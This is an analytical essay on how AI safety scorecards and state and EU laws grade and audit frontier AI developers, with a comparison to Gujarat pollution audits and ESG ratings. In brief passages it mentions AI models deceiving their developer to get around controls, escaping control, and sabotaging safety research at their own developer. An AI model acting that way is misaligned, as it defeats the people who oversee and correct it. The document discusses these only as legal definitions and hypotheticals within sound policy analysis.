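The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. The institute seems to have rounded scores down, since Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table but a C+ in the text above it. A difference of a few hundredths of a point can therefore change a company's grade.

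The choice of domains matters more. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, but each makes up a sixth of the overall score. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. Anthropic's six domain scores must add up to about 16 (6 × 2.66), and its D+ contributed roughly 1.5 of that. Without that domain, its average would be (16 − 1.5) / 5 = 2.9, a B-. The institute included existential safety because it thinks such planning is urgent and the main governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. A reader who disagrees with that choice would find it hard to tell from the overall grade how much it lowers the leading companies' scores.

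Averaging also hides disagreement. If three reviewers give a company a B, a C and an F, the average is (3.0 + 2.0 + 0) / 3 = 1.67, a D+. The company would get the same grade if all three agreed on a D+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart, although it quotes some of the reviewers' comments. For example, some reviewers found little to evaluate in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation.

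### Percentages for what frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues left much less to the individual grader. They did their study at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and covered only companies that had published a safety framework. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, partly because both have dedicated safety teams, even though neither company has published a framework.

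SaferAI groups its 65 criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who do this work. Each criterion has a checklist. To do well on risk tolerance, for example, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, which it could express as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a scenario.

The researchers then scored how fully each framework met each criterion. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. The researchers made the steps smaller near the ends of the scale to distinguish silence from a passing mention. Firm promises score higher than discretionary language.

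A grading sheet that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published for an earlier edition of its index shows how such weights work. In the part on decision-making, four criteria counted equally. Anthropic got 25% for naming the people responsible for each risk, 0% for having a risk committee of managers, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents. Its score for decision-making was therefore

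(25 + 0 + 75 + 75) / 4 ≈ 44%.

A managers' risk committee counted for a quarter of the decision-making score, which made up a quarter of risk governance, which made up a quarter of the total. A perfect score for the committee would have added 100 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ ≈ 1.6 percentage points to Anthropic's total. These weights make it easy for a company to see what it could gain from a particular change and for a critic to dispute a particular weight.

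SaferAI assigned 780 scores, rating 12 companies on 65 criteria each. One researcher did the first round of scoring for three of the dimensions, and a second did it for governance. Two others reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. For each score, SaferAI published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, which came to more than 100,000 words. An outsider who thinks a company deserved 50% instead of 25% can look up the passage and dispute the score.

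Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati technology company, with 24%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers chose a benchmark they call aspirational, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their practices, and the scores look terrible against it. Anthropic's 34% means that its framework contains about a third of what the researchers would like to see in one, not that the company has dealt with a third of the danger.

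They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights. This is the score a company would get if it copied the best provision among its peers for every criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
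| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The ceiling is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. In risk governance, companies have written good provisions that most of their peers haven't adopted. In risk analysis, OpenAI's score equals the ceiling, so the company could gain almost nothing by copying its rivals. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while some of the methods needed to analyse AI risks may not exist yet.

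The 51% figure is good evidence that companies could promise much more than they do, but it doesn't prove that any one company could adopt every provision at once. Some provisions may be burdensome in combination or suit only a certain kind of business. The figure is also a limited verdict on adequacy, because SaferAI checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could score well for stating a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

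Such scores go out of date quickly. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since rewritten. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Yes or no

Wang and colleagues addressed the narrower question of whether companies had done what they promised the White House. They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two authors separately made all 480 decisions, and had to support each one with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 (75.6%). All the authors then discussed the remaining 117 until they settled on a score for each.

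Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but some of it would have happened by chance. If both scorers had passed companies about 53% of the time, which is the average in the final results, they would have agreed on roughly

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50%

of decisions without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Here it would be about (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51. The authors' discussions settled about seven indicators for the average company, which together are worth 24 percentage points. Even with yes-or-no questions and wording taken straight from the promises, graders had a lot left to interpret.

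The authors deserve credit for publishing the agreement rate, because it lets readers see this. They also made their criteria more specific as disagreements came up. To pass the indicator on "empowering trust and safety teams", for instance, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. This was a practical way to handle vague promises, but it means they finished the rubric after seeing some of the evidence.

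The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the authors stopped collecting evidence. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The authors give 22.9% at one point, but the scores they report for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

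Some passes were easy to get. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images has four indicators, and companies that make no such models passed them automatically. Palantir passed 11 of 30 indicators, or 36.7%, including four through this rule. Without those four indicators, it would have passed 7 of 26, or 27%. The authors also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the authors note that its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

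These choices favour the companies, and the authors defend them as a minimum standard because the White House's wording was not clearer. I think the defence is reasonable for a compliance verdict, because a grader who reads extra duties into a vague promise is no longer checking the promise the company made. But this standard makes 53% a fairly generous figure.

### What raters cannot see

The most serious objection to all these scorecards is that the raters work mostly from public documents. The Future of Life Institute admits it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose enough about it, even though theft of the weights could defeat many other safeguards.

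This can make a grade too high or too low. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. A grader who read only the framework would have given xAI credit for the promise.

Reliance on documents may also favour large companies. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, received the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The members may keep their promises better, or they may have more staff to publish evidence. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

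The raters have a good reply to part of this objection. A company that makes a public promise, and is often praised for it, can reasonably be expected to show that it kept it. Stelling and colleagues say they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly anyway. For each of their indicators on weight security, Wang and colleagues found public evidence that at least one company had met it, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping thieves.

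However, this justifies a low grade for transparency, which readers will often take as a low grade for safety. A survey cannot solve this problem, because the institute cannot check the answers. No scorecard based on public documents would have caught the miscounted answer that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey.

Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One rewards developers for preventing customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still publish the safety framework it promised in Seoul and answer a survey, and Mistral did neither.

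### Raters with views of their own

Raters who are independent of the companies still aren't neutral. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for years for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. In March 2023, it circulated a letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Axios noted that the index's reviewers include several prominent researchers and advocates who have significant concerns about advanced AI.

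Strong views don't disqualify a rater. Anyone who judges whether safeguards are adequate needs some view of how dangerous the technology is, and a panel that considered the risk negligible would be no more neutral. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they used. It acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Readers who worry less about catastrophe than the panel does can give more weight to the grades for current harms.

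Two of the indicators in the information sharing domain are harder to defend, because they reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

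The Future of Life Institute organised that statement, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported, and calls it "our Statement on Superintelligence" in its newsletter. Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed it. The indicator's description in the index calls the statement an open letter with a broad coalition behind it and doesn't mention who organised it. The institute says it included the statement because an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That may be true, but a company could take superintelligence seriously and still think a ban is the wrong policy.

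The effect on the scores is probably small, though it could matter in close cases. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 4.3 / 30 ≈ 0.14 points. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, and Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points, and full marks for answering the survey could have added 0.07. Reviewers could ignore both indicators, and outsiders can't tell whether they did because the individual grades are confidential.

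Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was also an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). The institute left the grading to outside reviewers, who were fairly harsh on Google DeepMind, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism. Still, the scorecard itself should disclose such connections.

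SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest. It helped G42 write its framework, then ranked that framework third out of twelve, ahead of Meta's, Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes. G42 did best in risk governance, where it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic's 49%.

G42's framework could have scored well without any bias in the scoring. SaferAI presumably advised G42 to include the things SaferAI considers important, and a framework written on that advice would do well on SaferAI's rubric. That might even be a success, if the rubric captures what makes a framework good, but the high score isn't independent evidence that the advice was good. Because SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, outsiders can at least check whether it read G42's wording more generously than other companies'. It would have been better for someone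 outside SaferAI to grade that framework.

SaferAI also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the safety frameworks domain in the Future of Life Institute's index, although the institute's reviewers assigned the grades. Both scorecards ranked Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups of graders started from largely the same criteria.

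## The case for public rules and outside auditors

An independent rater cannot make a company answer its questions. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index ignored its survey, risking nothing worse than a lower grade. A legislature can make disclosure compulsory, and since January 2026 California has required every large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. A developer that withholds this information, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card, now risks a fine.

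Public rules also bind rivals. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause largely because it couldn't make its competitors pause too, and a rule that covered all of them would remove that excuse. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the California law, which a press release from his office describes as turning voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Voters can remove legislators who write weak rules, whereas nobody outside OpenAI chose its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI now accepts part of this argument. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards should replace this system.

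A law can also require every large developer, including unwilling ones, to open its files to an auditor. METR could examine how Anthropic surveyed its own staff because Anthropic cooperated, but Anthropic was free to refuse.

These are good reasons to let a public authority write the criteria. American states have mostly required developers to publish criteria and follow them, while letting the developers write most of the content.

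### What California wrote and what it left blank

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

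California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The definition applies only if an AI model causes the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold for severe harm much higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-run cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would therefore meet California's definition but not OpenAI's.

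SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds. The law contains no minimum standard for them and no duty to pause, and no official has to approve a framework before it takes effect. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers subject to SB 53. Alder says in its framework that it "may consider" outside testing. That describes an approach to outside testing, so Alder probably complies. Birch promised 30 days of outside testing and allowed 24, so it has broken its framework and the law. Birch could have avoided this if it had cut its promise to 24 days before it released the model. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The law therefore makes Birch's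 promise enforceable but also gives Birch a new reason to promise less.

The penalties under SB 53 are small, at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must have a framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, so critics who have accused OpenAI of breaking the law by departing from its own framework cannot take the company to court themselves. The law also doesn't provide for inspections. The state relies on what developers report and on employees, who are protected from retaliation if they reveal a violation or a serious danger.

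### Three other ways to divide the work

New York's version began as a stronger bill. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

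The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes further than California's in a few places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, which may make a framework like Alder's easier to challenge. It must report a critical incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers. The office can write rules and consider demanding further disclosures, but its rulemaking power doesn't clearly extend to setting the thresholds.

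Illinois was the first state to keep an audit requirement in its AI safety law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

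This arrangement has two weaknesses. The state receives the redacted copy too, so the company decides, within legal limits, which parts of its audit the authorities read. The auditor also checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote, so an auditor in Illinois could confirm that Alder spent ten minutes considering outside testing and have no duty to report that this was too little.

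The European Union gave public bodies more control over the content of safety commitments. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Independent experts chosen by the EU's AI Office drafted it over several rounds, with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups.

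A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable tiers of risk and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified ones. The developer still sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable, but the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require changes. A company may decline to sign, as Meta did, and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

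| Law | Who writes the criteria | Who can change them | Who checks | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, on ten required subjects | The developer, with a published reason | The Attorney General, using company reports and whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, in detail, on the same subjects | The developer; a state office can add disclosure rules | The state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
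| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on the same subjects | The developer, with a published reason | A yearly auditor and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Signed in July 2026; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, within content that the Code requires | The developer; the AI Office oversees revisions of the Code | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and the power to fine in August 2026 |

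A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a penalty of up to $600 million under the EU Act, 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

### OpenAI's request to California

California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. The gap comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, most of which requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

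On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers would monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had fought Wiener's first bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and had supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

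Some observers suspected a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra staff and monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies. OpenAI had made a similar point a year earlier while arguing against state rules, when it told Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs as large firms could.

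The moat argument is weaker than it looks, at least for now. California requires no framework from a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, and few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The burden would fall mainly on other large developers that monitor their models less than OpenAI does, which are the companies a safety rule ought to reach. Kimura's concern would become serious if California lowered the revenue limit, but he thinks the protections may be needed anyway.

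A better reason for caution is that OpenAI proposed wording that fits the accident it had just had. A rule about breaking into third parties' systems would not cover a model that sabotaged safety research at its own developer. OpenAI's experience is useful evidence about what can go wrong, but a legislature that copied its definition would let a developer write the criterion. The request also came in the last days of California's legislative session, and none of the four passed bills that Lehane endorsed in September amended SB 53.

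### Who would license the auditors

Two of those bills concern the people who check AI companies. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and follow independence and transparency rules. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks. As of 9 September, both had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. OpenAI would rather have Congress require independent assessments, with a single set of national standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to secrets.

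Licensing would fill a gap in the Illinois law, which requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI auditors lack the extensive standards that financial auditors have, so the early ones will have to decide for themselves how many documents to read, whom to interview and how large a deviation is "material". Two competent auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same company.

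After a series of corporate scandals, the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit corporation. The corporation decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors' work and fines them. A similar body for AI could set audit methods without writing the safety criteria. That would make compliance verdicts more consistent, but it would not address whether the commitments are adequate.

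SB 813 points toward judging adequacy, because an organisation that assesses risk has to form a view about how much risk there is. If no public body says how much is acceptable, the assessor will end up setting that standard too, and a private organisation will be writing the rubric instead of the developer. If the developer can choose among several designated organisations, it has an obvious reason to prefer the most lenient, and licensing them doesn't remove that incentive. The best evidence on how to remove it comes from factories in western India.

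### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The system had reasonable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify those who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

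It still worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that many auditors never took all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed about half in a reformed system with four parts:

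1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

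The researchers also sent engineers to some plants in the ordinary system, which showed how unreliable its audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without looking too good. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

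Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported 28.8% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23.4 percentage points, to about 5.4%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the reforms applied. The reforms therefore worked by changing the incentives of existing auditors, without the need to find more honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely moved. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator mostly punished extreme violations, so accurate reporting gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to clean up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where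 a plant exceeded it by less than half.

The study can't establish which of the four reforms mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call both figures tentative. They also warn that auditors and engineers might learn to collude over a longer period.

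### How much of this carries over to AI

On the points that mattered most in Gujarat, the Illinois law resembles the system that failed.

| | Gujarat's ordinary audits | Gujarat's reformed audits | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| How they set the fee | By negotiation, often below the cost of the work | A flat rate above cost, later with a bonus for accuracy | By negotiation, but payment can't depend on the result |
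| Limit on rehiring | Three years in a row | The plant has no choice | None |
| Who repeats the auditor's checks | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for a fifth of readings | The law requires nobody to |

Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the ban on paying for results is valuable. But neither rule stops a developer from hiring a different auditor next year. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the current fee doesn't depend on the findings.

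The Gujarat method suits compliance verdicts much better than adequacy verdicts. Pollution has a legal maximum and an instrument that measures it, so the engineers could show that an auditor was wrong. No instrument measures the chance that a model will help to cause a catastrophe, so two honest auditors could disagree about it and neither could prove the other careless. But a second team could check many of the underlying facts, such as whether the outside testers really had 30 days, whether the monitoring ran during every training run, and whether staff used the test that the framework specifies.

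Having few developers or auditors would be another difficulty. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. If Illinois had ten large developers and each was audited once a year, repeating a fifth of the audits would mean two a year, far too few to tell good auditors from bad. A regulator could instead recheck a random fifth of the findings in every audit. Assigning auditors at random also makes less sense if only three or four organisations are competent, and if each needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning financial auditors for more than one year where learning a client's books takes a lot of work.

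The researchers accept in principle that a market with so few auditors may need less policing, since each has a valuable reputation to lose. But they point out that, historically, even very concentrated audit and rating markets in the United States haven't kept reports reliable without public oversight.

The money is easier to arrange. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running the states' laws. Illinois could add audit fees to that charge, then choose and pay the auditors itself, but the legislature would first have to change the clause requiring developers to hire their own. The fines would then be the weakest part. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to have the same effect on a leading AI company.

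### Capture, delay and thin expertise

Companies can influence a legislature as well as a rubric, and critics can find plenty of examples in the history of these laws. New York dropped its audits under industry pressure. The ten subjects in SB 53 largely follow what leading developers were already publishing, which the legislature describes in its findings as an "industry best practice". In Europe, the experts drafting the Code held separate workshops for the companies it would cover. In Illinois, lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, Rewind 93.5 reported. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor and what an audit should include. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

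I expect some industry pressure in any competent process, because developers know things that legislators need to know. The danger is that developers win concessions nobody notices. Public lawmaking makes concessions easier to spot because a bill leaves a trail of drafts, amendments and votes. Anyone can see that New York's bill once had an audit clause and lost it, but outsiders don't see the drafts that a developer rejects before it publishes a framework. Industry pressure also doesn't always succeed. Illinois passed its audit requirement about three months after New York's governor signed a law without one.

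Delay is a harder objection to answer. The first audits under the Illinois law come almost 18 months after its signing, long enough for a developer to replace its framework several times. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the main definitions in the state's law, such as what counts as a frontier model, but the legislature still has to act on the advice. New York's approach is better suited to a fast-moving field because its office can issue rules without a new statute. It makes sense to put duties that should last, such as disclosure and access for auditors, in the law itself and leave the technical tests to rules that officials can revise.

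Officials who revise technical tests have to understand them, which is a problem for the states. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, Illinois to its emergency management agency, and New York to a department that supervises banks and insurers. None of them has much experience in judging whether a model could build a weapon. Hiring would help, and the fees on developers could pay for it. The Gujarat example suggests that the regulator can also leave some of the measuring to outside experts with no stake in the result. But it needs to see what they found, and Illinois made that harder by giving its own agencies the redacted report.

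State power is also limited. Congress could override the California, New York and Illinois laws, and no state can decide how fast the whole industry moves. After the Hugging Face break-in, the lawmakers behind those laws called on the leading companies to agree among themselves to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. In the statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, they also asked for independent verification of the agreement.

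## Why ESG raters disagree about the same company

Independent graders are less useful if competent ones reach different verdicts on the same company. There are too few AI scorecards to show how often this happens or why. But investors have had rival scorecards for ordinary companies since the 1980s, and economists have analyzed them item by item.

An ESG rating scores a company on environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. Specialist agencies collect the data, apply their own rubrics and sell the results to investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that by 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in assets had promised to consider ESG information. It was the first study to compare several agencies' ratings using every item that went into them.

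By contrast, different agencies' credit ratings have a correlation of about 0.99. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Credit ratings predict whether a borrower will default, and eventually the borrower either does or doesn't. No comparable event can prove an ESG rating wrong. In *Aggregate Confusion*, a later summary of the research, Berg (2025) expects the disagreement among ESG raters to last for this reason.

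### How far apart the raters are

*Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (Chatterji, Durand and colleagues, 2016) compared six well-known raters of corporate responsibility and found that their ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.3. Some disagreement was expected because the raters defined responsibility differently. But agreement stayed low after the researchers adjusted for the stated differences in definition, so the raters were also scoring the same things differently. The researchers had only a small part of the underlying data and couldn't tell how much each cause mattered.

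Berg and colleagues obtained much more. They asked six agencies for their ratings, the items behind them and their methods: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. All six had rated 924 of the same companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At the average, one agency's rating accounts for only 0.54² ≈ 29% of the variation in another's. (An older average of 0.61 comes from a 2019 draft which, as MIT Sloan reported, covered five agencies and left out MSCI.)

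Agreement averaged 0.53 on the environment, 0.42 on social matters and 0.30 on governance. The low figure for governance is surprising because governance includes some of the easiest facts to check. Across all six raters, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth can be below average according to another agency. An earlier draft of the article compared the top fifths of six raters, each containing 184 companies, and found only 15 companies in all six. The raters agreed slightly more about the worst companies, with 23 in all six bottom fifths.

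Fifteen is still far more than chance would produce. Six raters ranking companies at random would almost certainly agree on none (the expected number is 924 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.06), so the ratings have some information in common. *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, by Berg, Koelbel and colleagues, used other agencies' ratings to correct for the errors in each agency's ratings. This typically made the estimated link between ESG performance and stock returns 2.1 times as large. Under the standard assumptions for such a correction, that would mean slightly less than half of the variation in a typical rating reflects what the raters are all trying to measure (1 / 2.1 ≈ 0.48).

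### Splitting a disagreement into three parts

Two raters can differ in what they count (scope), how they score it (measurement) and how much it matters (weight). To separate these differences, Berg and colleagues first had to make the six agencies' rubrics comparable. The agencies used 709 indicators between them, from 38 at Moody's ESG to 282 at Refinitiv. The researchers created a category for each subject on which at least two agencies had an indicator, 64 in all, and kept indicators that only one agency used separate. The water category, for example, contains Refinitiv's indicators for water use, recycling and discharge, and MSCI's for managing water shortages.

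All six raters covered just ten of the categories, including energy, product safety and executive pay. Only three covered taxes.

The researchers then averaged each rater's indicators within each category and used regression to estimate how much weight the rater gave each category. These estimated rubrics explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and at least 90% in every other rater's.

Suppose rater A gives a category the score a and the weight p, rater B gives it the score b and the weight q, and c is a common weight fitted to both raters. The gap between their total ratings is then

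A's rating − B's rating = scope + measurement + weight,

where

- scope = the sum of p × a over categories that only A covers, minus the sum of q × b over categories that only B covers;
- measurement = the sum of c × (a − b) over the categories they share;
- weight = the sum of (p − c) × a − (q − c) × b over the categories they share.

Here is a small example with two hypothetical raters.

| Category | Rater A | Rater B |
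|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 |
| Labour | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 60 × 0.4 = 24 |
| Lobbying | Not covered | 20 × 0.2 = 4 |
| Total | 70 | 44 |

The gap is 26 points. With a common weight of 0.45 for emissions and labour, it splits as follows:

- scope: 0 − 0.2 × 20 = −4
- measurement: 0.45 × (80 − 40) + 0.45 × (60 − 60) = 18
- weight: (0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 60) − (−0.05 × 40 − 0.05 × 60) = 7 + 5 = 12

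Most of the gap comes from the raters' different scores for emissions. The company did badly on lobbying, and B would have given it 50 instead of 44 if B had ignored lobbying and weighted the other two categories equally. Yet scope seems to narrow the gap by 4 points, because even a lobbying score of 20 adds to B's total. The loss is counted under weight instead, because covering lobbying left B with less weight for the categories where the company did better.

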